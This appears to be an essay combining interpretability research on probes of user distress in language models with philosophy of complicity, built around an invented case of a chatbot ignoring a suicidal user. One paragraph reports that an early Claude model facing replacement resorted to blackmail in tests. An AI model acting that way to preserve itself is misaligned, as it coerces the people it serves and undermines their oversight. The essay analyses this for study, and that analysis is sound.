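# Internal representations of user distress and the knowledge condition for machine complicity

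## What would it mean for a chatbot to know that a user is at risk?

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude runs on a language model, a neural network that produces text. People use chatbots for homework and tax questions, and sometimes tell them about thoughts of suicide. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, have found that the numbers a model computes while processing a message carry information about emotion, including the writer's emotional state. So a model can in some sense register that a user is in distress and still produce a reply that doesn't address it.

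Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong committed mainly by someone else. Most philosophical accounts attach a knowledge condition, under which the complicit agent must know about the wrong and its own contribution to it, or be culpably ignorant of them, meaning that it could and should have found out. Does a chatbot that registers suicidal risk and carries on talking meet that condition? Lawsuits over users' suicides have made the question practical. A father's suit alleging that ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide is one of 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

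An agent can know that it is contributing to a harm without intending that harm. In *When The AI Says To Kill*, the journalist McHugh reports that Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults and coercion, thinks coercion in law requires intent, which AI cannot currently have. Kunz's view leaves open whether a chatbot can have such knowledge.

### From a conversation to a reply

The program first cuts the conversation into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 entries. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the lists as a shared channel from which every layer reads and to which it adds its own result:

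activations after a layer = activations before it + attention output + perceptron output

The activations are the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one piece of text. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the activations at the last word of a message can depend on a sentence from an hour earlier. The perceptron, a smaller network inside the layer, transforms the information at each position separately.

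After the last layer, the model converts the activations at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats this until the reply is complete. When the user writes another message, the model's input is the whole conversation so far, so a hopeless remark from early in the evening can still affect the activations late at night.

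Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) uses the way models are trained to explain why any of these numbers would be related to a person's mood. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. An angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one, so a model that detects anger will predict the message better. Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant, and the assistant retains what the model learned in the first stage.

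### Representations, probes and steering

A representation is a pattern in a model's activations that carries information about something, such as the user's mood. The pattern usually spans many activations. Barez and colleagues explain that individual units in a network often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers tend to look for patterns across all the activations. A distress representation carries information about how distressed the user is, as the model interprets it. A risk representation would carry information about suicidal risk specifically, and a model might represent distress without representing risk.

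A representation of distress also differs from distress itself. The Anthropic researchers found patterns for emotion concepts in the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they say explicitly that this does not show whether models feel. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, a Stanford neuroscience group's summary of the same work, notes that when characters in a text had different emotions, the model represented each character's emotion separately.

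To find a representation, researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from a network's activations. Alain and Bengio introduced probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a network contributes. They found that a probe could separate the categories more easily in deeper layers.

The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Here is one for a toy model with four activations instead of thousands. Message A is a plain request for help with a letter, and Message B is despairing.

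| Weight | Activation, message A | Product | Activation, message B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| −1.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| **Sum** | | **0.1** | | **3.3** |

With a threshold of 2, the probe labels message B "high distress" and leaves message A alone.

The weights come from labelled examples. In *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation*, Star, Aquilina and Lin (2026) built distress probes of this type for two small open models. They cut conversations off at successive points and had another language model label each stretch as showing no distress, mild distress, or moderate distress and above. They recorded the activations at the last token of each stretch and fitted weights to predict the label from them. The probes scored about 0.76 on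 a standard measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

Star and colleagues say their probe should be judged by whether it recovers what the model itself represents as distress, not by whether it agrees with human judges. Their main model's estimates of distress tended to be high, and it rarely represented a user as showing none at all. A high probe reading is therefore primarily evidence of how the model represents the user, and is evidence of the user's actual distress only to the extent that this representation is accurate.

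A probe can also succeed without detecting distress itself. It may detect something that tends to accompany distress, such as certain words, or it may be flexible enough to fit noise. As a control, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones. An accuracy of 76% on real labels and 70% on random ones is very little evidence that the model represents distress. A larger problem remains even when a probe passes this control, because the information may be present in the activations without affecting any later computation.

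Researchers can address that gap with steering, which means adding a pattern to the activations, or removing it, and checking whether the output changes. In the toy model, adding 0.4 times each weight to the activations of message A turns them into 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4, and the probe's sum rises from 0.1 to 2.6. The message is as bland as before, but the model now computes its reply from activations that the probe scores as high distress. To remove the pattern from message B, researchers subtract 0.528 times each weight from its activations, which brings the sum to zero. If the replies change in the expected direction, that is evidence of causal use, meaning that the representation affects what the model says.

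In test scenarios from Anthropic's study, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that was about to be replaced, and it used blackmail 22% of the time. Adding the internal pattern for desperation raised the rate, and adding the pattern for calm lowered it. The desperation pattern concerned the assistant's own situation rather than a user's, so the result shows how steering works and that emotion representations can affect behavior. It doesn't show whether a representation of the user's distress has a similar effect.

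A negative result is harder to interpret. If researchers remove a pattern and the replies stay the same, the model may never have used the pattern, or it may also store the same information elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn about this, and add that even a successful intervention may not reveal the entire mechanism.

### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, a man named Owen asks a chatbot at eight in the evening for help with a letter ending the lease on his flat, and the model drafts one. Over the next three hours he keeps asking for changes, and the remarks he makes along the way get darker. He says he has lost his job and stopped answering his sister's calls. At ten he writes that he can't see the point of next month. Shortly before eleven he says that everyone would get on better without him, and asks for a shorter letter with a line about who will collect the dog. The model makes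 both changes and offers to adjust the tone, and this reply, like all the earlier ones, mentions only the letter.

With the weights from the table, a probe on the model's activations gives scores of 0.1 at eight o'clock, 1.4 at ten and 3.3 for the last message. The last score is above the table's threshold for high distress.

The story deliberately leaves out any statement by Owen that he intends to kill himself. It also leaves out any evidence that the model represents risk as well as the distress that the probe detects. The letter itself is innocuous, since a man who has lost his job and is moving in with a friend might ask for the same one.

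The same ambiguity occurs in real conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how an ordinary-looking request can take on another meaning after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI reports that new training improved safe responses by 50% in its tests of long conversations involving suicide and self-harm, so a current model may well do better than Owen's. Cases that develop gradually do seem harder. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, Anthropic judged 98.6% of replies appropriate when a single message carried clear risk, but only 86% of the longer conversations.

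The failure is also realistic. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three collections of messages in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The models' risky replies were mainly due to inattention to the disclosure, and also to refusal to engage. Owen's model is inattentive in the same way, and his messages are less explicit than an open disclosure.

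### What "the system knew" can mean

Suppose Owen's sister later reads the conversation and says the system knew. She might mean the model that wrote the replies, a separate program that screens messages, or the company that runs both.

If she means the model, the evidence is the probe's reading of 3.3. The model's activations contained a pattern that a probe can classify as high distress, but somebody has to train the probe and run it to get that reading. Otherwise, the pattern still occurs while the model computes its reply, but nobody sees it.

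The screening program is a moderation classifier, which scores messages for risk and has no part in writing the replies. OpenAI's classifier for software developers returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, including one for speakers who say that they are harming themselves or intend to. A developer can request these scores along with a reply, but the chat model "still generates normally", and if the reply appears on the screen as the model produces it, the scores arrive only once it is complete. The developer decides how to use them. On Anthropic's own site, a small classifier scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking. When it flags a conversation, the website, not the model, displays a banner with helplines, so Owen could have seen one beside a reply about the dog.

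A classifier of this sort is often a neural network with its own activations. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman, 2026) examined classifiers trained to detect suicidal thinking in Reddit posts, and searched their activations for patterns corresponding to risk factors such as family trouble and financial crisis. Adding artificial posts on neglected topics to the training data made the patterns for those topics more distinct. A chatbot service could therefore have a representation of risk in its classifier but none in the model that writes the replies. Conversely, because Owen states no intention, a classifier trained to detect stated intentions might give him a low score while the chat model's activations register his distress.

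The company's staff usually learn of a conversation only after an automated system has flagged it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one such process, for adults who have named a friend or relative in advance. When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation and decides whether to send the notification. OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. People are involved because automated systems may pick up signals without fully capturing intent or nuance, as OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) concedes. If nothing flags Owen, it is quite likely that no employee ever reads what he wrote.

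Information can cross from one of these to another. OpenAI has a separate model write short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs and has trained ChatGPT to use them in later conversations, so what one program detected becomes part of another's input. Probes can carry information the other way, from the chat model to the company. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compares several probe designs for Google's model with classifiers that are themselves language models. The simplest design averages the weighted sum over all the tokens in a text. If Owen's chatbot had run a distress probe like that during the conversation, the company's servers could have held the 3.3 before he closed the window, whether or not anyone there ever looked at it.

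## What does an agent have to know to be complicit?

If Owen's sister says that the system knew, she is accusing somebody, and how much knowledge the accusation requires depends on what complicity is. The most detailed account of complicity comes from Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. Their book opens with a young soldier asking Lepora, after a medical information session in a very poor, war-torn country, whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes, and then wondered, as Hugo Slim recounts in his review of the book (2013), whether her answer had made her complicit in any rape he went on to commit. Most accomplices in this literature drive getaway cars or supply burglary tools, but Lepora contributed only one word, so her case is unusually close to that of a chatbot like Owen's, which contributes only words.

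### The minimum conditions

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, set out the least that an agent must do and know to be complicit at all. All of the following have to hold:

- The agent makes a contribution that is neither involuntary nor accidental.
- The agent knows that its action contributes to what someone else is doing, or is culpably ignorant of this.
- The agent knows that the other person's act is wrong, or is culpably ignorant of this.

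The contribution can be small or even turn out to be unnecessary. In their précis of the book (2017), Lepora and Goodin include contributions that are only potentially causal. If the first assassin's shot kills, a back-up assassin who never fires has still contributed, because they judge a contribution by what the agent could have expected at the time.

A complicit agent must intend only the contributing action itself, such as signing a cheque, and need not want what the recipient does with the money. In one of Lepora and Goodin's examples, a doctor charges a huge fee to prescribe drugs to a wife who he knows will use them to keep her husband asleep while she sees her lover. The doctor doesn't share her purpose, and would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another, but he is still complicit. So even if AI cannot have the intent that Kunz thinks coercion requires,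 a chatbot might still be complicit. It would have to write its reply voluntarily, in whatever sense a model can do anything voluntarily, and meet the knowledge condition.

An agent can be blamed for what it doesn't know if its ignorance is culpable. Lepora and Goodin define culpable ignorance in terms of what the agent "could and should have known", meaning that the agent was able to find it out and should have spent enough time and effort doing so. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two examples from fertility clinics. A doctor who doesn't know that an extra treatment is ineffective is to blame if a professional in that role should know it, but not if the doctor is ignorant because a company has hidden the negative results.

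In a conversation, one could find out a lot by asking. Owen's chatbot could have asked him whether he was thinking about suicide, in the sense that the question is no harder to generate than an offer to adjust the tone. But that may not be the sense of "could" that matters, since a model that represents no risk may have nothing to prompt the question. The company could have run a probe, and if it chose not to because it wanted to avoid learning the answer, that would be wilful blindness.

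In Lepora and Goodin's phrase, an agent that meets the conditions has a case to answer. The blame is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the agent but other considerations may outweigh it. Slim mentions Oskar Schindler, who consorted with Nazis and contributed to their war effort while protecting more than a thousand Jews. Lepora's answer to the soldier may be a similar case, and so may some replies that keep a person at risk talking.

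### Scoring a pharmacist

Lepora and Goodin treat blame for complicity as a function of four things: how bad the principal wrong is, how responsible the agent is for contributing, how much the agent contributes, and how far the agent shares the wrongdoer's purposes. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, writes the function out like this:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

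Responsibility depends on voluntariness, knowledge of the contribution and knowledge of the wrongness. According to the book, an agent that lacks any of these isn't responsible and bears no blame. The size of the contribution depends on how central it is to the wrong, how close it is to the wrong in the causal chain, and whether anyone can still reverse it. Its timing, the agent's role in the planning and the agent's responsiveness to the wrongdoer also matter.

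Suppose a pharmacist, Marta, serves a man collecting medicine for his elderly aunt. He jokes twice that the old lady will sign anything once she's had it. Marta suspects that he means to drug his aunt and get her to sign over her house. There is a queue, and Marta hands over the medicine.

The numbers are only illustrative. Badness runs from 0 to 10, and this wrong scores 8. The simplest way to respect the zero rule is to score each part of responsibility from 0 to 1 and multiply the scores. Nobody is forcing Marta, so voluntariness is 1. She has no doubt that robbing an old woman like this would be wrong, so knowledge of wrongness is also 1. She only suspects that she is contributing to such a robbery, so her knowledge of contributing is 0.6, and her responsibility is 1 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

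Lepora and Goodin measure the centrality of a contribution by considering all the ways the wrong might happen, weighting each by its probability, and taking the share in which the contribution is necessary. If the nephew is equally likely to get the medicine from Marta or from somewhere else, the centrality of her contribution is 0.5. If we ignore the other aspects of contribution and assume she shares none of his purpose, her blame is (0.6 × 8 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0) = 2.4.

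The table varies the case, with badness at 8 and contribution at 0.5 throughout.

| Marta's situation | Voluntariness | Knows she contributes | Knows it is wrong | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She suspects the plan | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 2.4 |
| One phone call would have settled it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4.0 |
| There was no sign of a plan and no way to find out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
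| She knows, and the nephew has promised her a cut | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7.0 |
| She knows, and he is threatening her | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the row with the phone call, culpable ignorance counts as knowledge. Lepora and Goodin put someone who should have known on the same side of the threshold as someone who knew. That leaves open whether the two are equally to blame, and a reader who thinks failing to check is less bad than knowing could put Marta somewhere between 2.4 and 4.0.

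I wouldn't be the first to find the arithmetic awkward.

Slim calls the framework "a bit clunky" but expects it to help people think through their predicaments. The framework doesn't multiply shared purpose by contribution, so an onlooker who approves of the nephew's plan but does nothing would get a positive score, even though, according to the same summary, someone who contributes nothing isn't complicit. The summary counts a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint as complicit but blameless, while the book's minimum conditions exclude involuntary contributions, so the teller's status depends on whether giving in to a threat is involuntary. These problems matter less than the zero rule, under which an agent who lacks either kind of knowledge, and isn't culpably ignorant, bears no blame for complicity however terrible the wrong.

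### What rival accounts require

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz thinks that knowledge is not enough to make someone complicit. An accomplice must also have a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something that a group is doing together. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) quotes his principle that people are accountable for what others do when they "intentionally participate in the wrong they do or harm they cause". The principle applies regardless of how much difference their participation makes. Kutz's example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that, he argues, no single bomber made a difference. *Causeless complicity* (Kutz, 2007) extends the point to US government lawyers whose memoranda gave legal cover for the torture of detainees. Much of the abuse would probably have happened anyway,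 but Kutz argues that this doesn't clear the lawyers.

On this view Marta is not complicit, because she doesn't see herself as taking part in the nephew's project. Owen's chatbot probably isn't complicit either, since the only thing it and Owen are doing together is writing a letter. Lepora and Goodin reply that Kutz conflates participating in a project with contributing to it. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop, and people can contribute to a wrong from the outside in the same way. That seems right about Marta, since most people would blame her at least a little.

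Legal systems have disagreed on the same issue. When Kutz was writing, knowing that one's acts would tend to help a crime was enough for complicity in the United Kingdom, while the dominant American rule required a purpose of helping it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Jogee* (2016) has since moved English law towards requiring an intention to assist or encourage. *The Contribution of Complicity* argues that complicity should require both an intention to contribute and enough knowledge of the other person's plans to see that they are criminal.

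Lawson takes a middle position. He agrees with Kutz that an accomplice need not make an actual difference, but he replaces intentional participation with knowing contribution. His example is motorists, who don't share a goal of changing the climate but can know that their emissions add to the harm. He is less sure about motorists who don't know. He writes that what people ought to recognize about their actions matters, but in a footnote he limits his principle to what they actually know, because otherwise he would have to say how far people must educate themselves about the hidden consequences of everything they do. So for now, unlike Lepora and Goodin, he doesn't treat culpable ignorance as enough for complicity.

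Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that complicity requires causation. Principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, and accomplices make theirs through principals. Failing to prevent a wrong can be enough, but often it isn't, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. How well placed they are depends partly on how much they know about what is going on. In this argument, knowledge extends an agent's responsibility but isn't a separate condition of it. Petersson also defends the causal requirement in *Co-responsibility and Causal Involvement* (2013), arguing that holding someone to account for an event assumes that her actions and intentions help explain why it happened.

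Donohue, in *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, thinks that accounts of complicity based on causation or intention miss people who say nothing. In one example, Benedict sits on the board of a corporation, knows it is doing serious wrong, and raises no objection. He may not intend to help, and speaking up might have changed nothing, yet he seems complicit. Donohue explains this by arguing that people have duties concerning one another's moral deliberation, and that someone who fails in such a duty regarding another person's wrongful act is complicit in it. The definition doesn't mention knowledge. But Benedict knows what the corporation is doing, and it is hard to see how he could have a duty to object to something he had no way of discovering. Donohue also lists Lepora and Goodin among the writers who require intentional participation, which is hard to reconcile with their example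 of the doctor who would happily have sold the prescription twice.

Of all these accounts, Donohue's comes closest to describing what went wrong in Owen's conversation. Donohue thinks that people must take reasonable care not to confirm other people's false beliefs, whether by speech or by omission. He cites Sanford Goldberg's argument that speakers may assume that silent listeners don't object. Owen writes that everyone would get on better without him, and the reply is about the dog, so he could reasonably conclude that there was no objection to his remark.

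| Account | Must the agent make a causal contribution? | What must the agent have in mind? | Must someone else do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lepora and Goodin | Yes, actual or potential | Knowledge or culpable ignorance of the contribution and the wrong | Yes |
| Kutz | No | An intention to do one's part | No, causing harm is enough |
| Lawson | No | Knowledge of contributing to a harmful outcome | No, a harmful outcome is enough |
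| Gardner | Yes, possibly by failing to prevent | No fixed state, though knowledge affects responsibility | Yes |
| Donohue | No | Whatever gives rise to a duty to speak | Yes |

### Three facts to be known

Lepora and Goodin's two kinds of knowledge can be divided further when the agent is a language model talking to someone like Owen. There are then three facts that it might or might not know:

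- The user is at risk of suicide.
- The model's own reply contributes to the harm.
- Contributing in this way is wrong.

People tend to learn the first two facts together. Once Marta suspects what the nephew is planning, she can see that the medicine in her hand is part of it. A model could easily represent one fact without the other. The probe's reading of 3.3 is rather weak evidence about the first fact, since the probe detects distress and not risk, and the reading is no evidence about the effect of a reply. The model might represent Owen's despair much as it would represent the despair of a character in a novel, whom no reply can help or harm.

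A chatbot can probably explain, if asked, why it is wrong to ignore a person who may be suicidal. To know the third fact, it would also have to connect that principle with this reply to this user, just as Marta's general belief that robbery is wrong would matter little if she had never connected it with the nephew. Philosophers disagree about how much awareness of wrongness blame requires, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* lists the mere capacity for awareness as one candidate.

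The relevant information may also be split between systems and people. A moderation classifier might detect the risk while a separate model writes the reply, and only the company's staff might understand why that reply is a bad one. Lepora and Goodin's conditions apply to one agent at a time, so combining the information held by the classifier, the model and the staff doesn't satisfy the knowledge condition unless there is some reason to treat them as a single agent.

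### The missing principal wrong

Lepora and Goodin define complicity as contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Marta's customer fits this definition because he would be wronging his aunt. If Owen killed himself, he would be both the person who acts and the person harmed, and it is far from obvious that he would be wronging anyone. If he would not be, then contributing to his death would not make an agent complicit under this definition, however much the agent knew.

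Suppose Marta's customer is collecting his own medicine, and she suspects he means to harm himself. If harming himself would not be a wrong, its badness as a wrong is 0 instead of 8, so her score falls from 2.4 to 0 and would stay there even if she were certain. A pharmacist who knowingly helped a despairing man end his life would then bear no blame, while one who half suspected a fraud would bear some. Hardly anyone would accept that, so either the man's act is a wrong or Marta's blame has some other source.

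Owen's suicide could be a wrong for which he is not to blame. Lepora and Goodin separate the badness of a wrong from the blameworthiness of the person who commits it, so a suicide might be a wrong that illness or desperation entirely excuses. But a wrong has to wrong somebody, and not every suicide seems to. Kennedy and Ramirez, in *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, mention a spouse who dies to hurt a partner and a terminally ill patient who wants relief. The spouse arguably wrongs someone, but the patient doesn't seem to. They reject the view, which they regard as orthodox among clinicians, that suicidal desires are always irrational products of mental illness, and they think it can be wrong to prevent some suicides. They also accept that many such desires rest on mistakes, such as the false belief that nobody cares. Owen, whose sister has been calling, may well be making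 that mistake. If so, his death would be a terrible loss, above all to him, but he would not have wronged anybody.

Another solution is to require only a harm, not a wrong, as Kutz and Lawson both do. Similarly, in debates about drug services, where the person harmed is again the one who acts, the philosophers Timothy Kirschenheiter and John Corvino assess the complicity of needle exchanges by asking whether they enable, facilitate or condone a harm, according to *An ethical defense of safer supply* (2026). Stanbury and colleagues also loosen the condition when they describe complicit agents as contributing to "broader problems". But if harm is enough, a landlord who knows that Owen is in despair and accepts his notice on the flat may be complicit. Lawson's principle would also make Owen and the chatbot joint contributors to a harm for which both are accountable, which would make Owen an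 accomplice in his own death.

#### The developer as wrongdoer

The principal wrong may belong to a third party. Suppose it was wrong for the developer to release the chatbot knowing that it often missed danger in long conversations. The model would then contribute to that wrong, much as a doctor can contribute to a clinic's. Stanbury and colleagues describe a fertility clinic that advertises unproven extra treatments and whose board encourages doctors to use them routinely. They argue that a doctor who offers these treatments is complicit, because she knows what the clinic is doing and the clinic depends on doctors to do it.

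But this changes what the model would have to know. The doctor is complicit because she knows about the clinic's policy, so the model would have to know about the developer's tests and release decisions. It could read Owen perfectly and know none of that. It is also doubtful that a model is separate from its developer in the way a doctor is separate from a clinic. Blomberg, in *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* (2023), compares a man who brings about a death through another person's free act with a man who shoots the victim himself. The other person is presumably responsible too, but the gun is not, so if a model is more like the gun, it is not the developer's accomplice.

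#### Encouragement as a wrong of its own

Encouraging or assisting a suicide might be wrong in itself, whether or not suicide is. In that case, the one who encourages it is responsible only for the encouragement. By contrast, Kutz stresses that an accomplice is liable for someone else's crime, not for a separate crime of complicity. Some philosophers think nobody can be responsible for another person's conduct, a principle that Boult quotes from H. D. Lewis in *Epistemic Complicity*. On that view, it would hardly matter whether the suicide itself was wrong. Boult also takes from the legal scholar Sanford Kadish the idea that nobody can do some acts, such as eating or going for a run, through another person. Suicide is one of these acts by definition, so a chatbot could never be the principal in a user's suicide, but it could be the principal in encouraging it.

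This works well for a chatbot that praises a user's plan to die. To be complicit, it would have to know, or be culpably ignorant of, what it was encouraging. Owen's chatbot praises nothing and assists only with a letter about a lease. People also disagree about when assistance is wrong. *Conscientious objection in euthanasia and assisted suicide* (2025), a systematic review, covers 58 articles. Complicity comes up in 32 of them, sometimes over an act as indirect as referring a patient. A doctor who thinks assisted dying is wrong has a principal wrong to worry about when making a referral, but a colleague who disagrees could make the same referral and see nothing to be complicit in.

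#### A duty of care

Someone can breach a duty of care even when there is no principal wrong. A swimming teacher who ignores a struggling child wrongs the child, even if nobody else has done anything wrong and the child jumped in against instructions. Likewise, anyone who owes a distressed user a duty of care wrongs that user by ignoring signs of danger, whether or not suicide is wrong. Marta owes her customers this duty, which is probably why her score of zero looked so implausible.

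One might object that Owen's own choice comes between the reply and his death. Blomberg denies that a person's responsibility for an outcome shrinks merely because someone else's free act brings it about. But his example is a killing, and Owen has a say over his own life that a killer doesn't have over a victim's. Kennedy and Ramirez's argument gives the objection some force against forcible intervention. It has much less force against asking Owen whether he was thinking about suicide, because asking would not have overridden any choice of his.

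A duty of care fits Owen's case best, although breaching it is strictly neglect rather than complicity. It requires much the same knowledge as complicity does. The teacher must know that the child is in danger and that what she does next could make a difference, or be culpable for not knowing, but the wrong she has to recognize is her own failure to act. Someone must also hold the duty. A company that offers conversation to people in distress plausibly can, but it is much less clear that a model can. If only the company holds the duty, the company could still breach it through a reply its model wrote, and it would then matter whether what the model registered about Owen counts as the company's knowledge.

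## What do language models represent about a user's emotional state?

Whether the knowledge would belong to the model or the company, the model must first contain something that could count as knowledge. Early work on what chat models represent about their users dealt with demographics rather than mood. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. Distress is harder to study because it can change from one message to the next, but researchers use similar methods and face some of the same problems.

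### Age, gender, education and status

The researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew, so they had language models write 13,900 of them. To read an attribute, they ended each conversation with an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. On conversations held out of training, the best probe for each attribute was right 94% to 98% of the time. Accuracy tended to rise in deeper layers, which suggests that the probes detected something the model had computed and not just the words of the conversation.

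Chen and colleagues also trained probes without the unfinished sentence, on the last token of the user's own message. These were nearly as accurate, at 91% to 96%, which suggests that the model doesn't compute attributes such as age only to complete the sentence. These probes also worked better for steering. The researchers asked the model 30 questions per attribute while pushing its activations towards one kind of user or the opposite kind, and GPT-4 could match the answers to the users in 93% to 100% of cases. Some answers changed in substance as well as tone. When asked how to get to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's status to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

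Nineteen people then tried a dashboard that displayed the probes' readings beside the chat and let them change how the model represented them. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, well below the accuracy on the artificial conversations. This may be because real people don't reveal their age and education as clearly as invented ones do. Averaged over all turns, the readings were less accurate for women (58.6%) than for men (70.4%).

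One man who asked what to wear to a party kept getting suggestions for dresses. The dashboard showed that the model had classified him as a woman, which was incorrect but consistent with how the model was treating him.

### Distress from one message to the next

Star and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's replies change with its estimate of the user's distress. They had a language model split 472 posts from five Reddit support communities into fragments, usually four to eight per post, keeping the author's own words. They then sent the fragments one at a time to two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, as if the author were chatting, and collected about 6,300 replies. A probe measured the model's estimate of the user's distress at every turn without affecting the replies.

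The training conversations for the probes came in equal parts from a collection of emotional-support dialogues and from ordinary ChatGPT logs. The researchers fitted a probe at every layer and averaged the predictions of the best three, which for Llama were layers 10, 14 and 15 of 32. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the probe's "mild" readings are correct) with recall (how many of the truly "mild" cases it finds):

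F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Llama's probes scored 0.93 for no distress, 0.61 for mild distress and 0.74 for moderate distress or above. These average to the 0.76 given earlier, compared with 0.70 for OLMo. So the probes are good at recognizing conversations without distress and much worse at grading distress when it is present. This matters for someone like Owen, whose messages show mild distress before they show anything more severe.

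#### Less teaching, and perhaps more validation

A language model then labelled each reply with up to three kinds of support. The clearest change was in teaching, or explaining facts or skills. It appeared in 35.8% of Llama's replies when the probe indicated no distress and 8.3% when it indicated moderate distress or above. Teaching also declined in OLMo. The teaching labels were fairly reliable. The labelling model's agreement with two human annotators was 0.48 and 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

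Validation, or agreeing with the user's view or conduct, rose with estimated distress in Llama, from 28.4% to 59.4%. This result is less reliable because the labelling model's agreement with the annotators was only 0.20 and 0.33, and the annotators agreed with each other even less, at 0.16. OLMo validated users in 60% to 67% of its replies whatever their estimated distress. Referrals to outside help rose with estimated distress in both models, by 8.7 percentage points in Llama, so sympathy didn't simply replace substance.

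In one conversation, a 16-year-old boy said that his girlfriend was pregnant. The probe read at least moderate distress in his opening message, where he called himself stupid, but only mild distress in the next one, where he mentioned the pregnancy and asked for advice. Two messages later, he asked what to buy and where to find parenting courses. The model gave him general advice and told him he would be an amazing dad. When the researchers sent the same model his whole post at once, it suggested parenting courses, financial planning and a talk with a trusted adult.

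These are correlations, and the wording of a message could explain both the reading of the user's emotional state and the reply. For example, people who ask factual questions tend to sound calmer and also tend to get explanations.

#### The upward bias

The researchers also compared the probe's readings with people's ratings of the same posts. The two matched in 56.8% of turns. Where people had seen no distress, the probe read none in only 17.6% of turns, mild distress in 55.4%, and moderate or greater distress in the remaining 27%.

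The comparison puts the probe at a slight disadvantage because people rated whole posts, while the probe read conversations still in progress. A post that is calm overall can contain a miserable sentence. The bias might also come from the language model that labelled the training conversations rather than from Llama.

The mix of training data suggests another explanation. If most of the support dialogues involve distress and most of the ordinary logs don't, a probe can score highly on its own test by detecting that someone is seeking support. It would then also label nearly every post from a support forum as distressed, which is roughly what happened. Whatever the cause, a reading of "mild" from this probe is poor evidence that someone asking for support is distressed.

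### 171 emotion vectors

Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 covers many more emotions in a much larger model. The researchers looked for an emotion vector for each of 171 words, from "happy" to "worthless". An emotion vector is a list of weights, like the ones in a probe, but the researchers computed it by averaging instead of fitting it to labels. They did this in four steps:

1. The model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, about 205,000 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so a story about a terrified character had to convey the terror through actions, thoughts and circumstances.
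2. The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
3. They subtracted the average across all the emotions, which left what was distinctive about each one.
4. They removed the patterns that varied most in a set of emotionally neutral conversations, since those patterns presumably reflect something other than emotion.

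emotion vector = average for this emotion − average for all emotions − neutral patterns

On unrelated documents, each vector gave its highest readings for passages that involved the emotion it represented. The vectors differed mainly by whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, and their order on this scale had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings.

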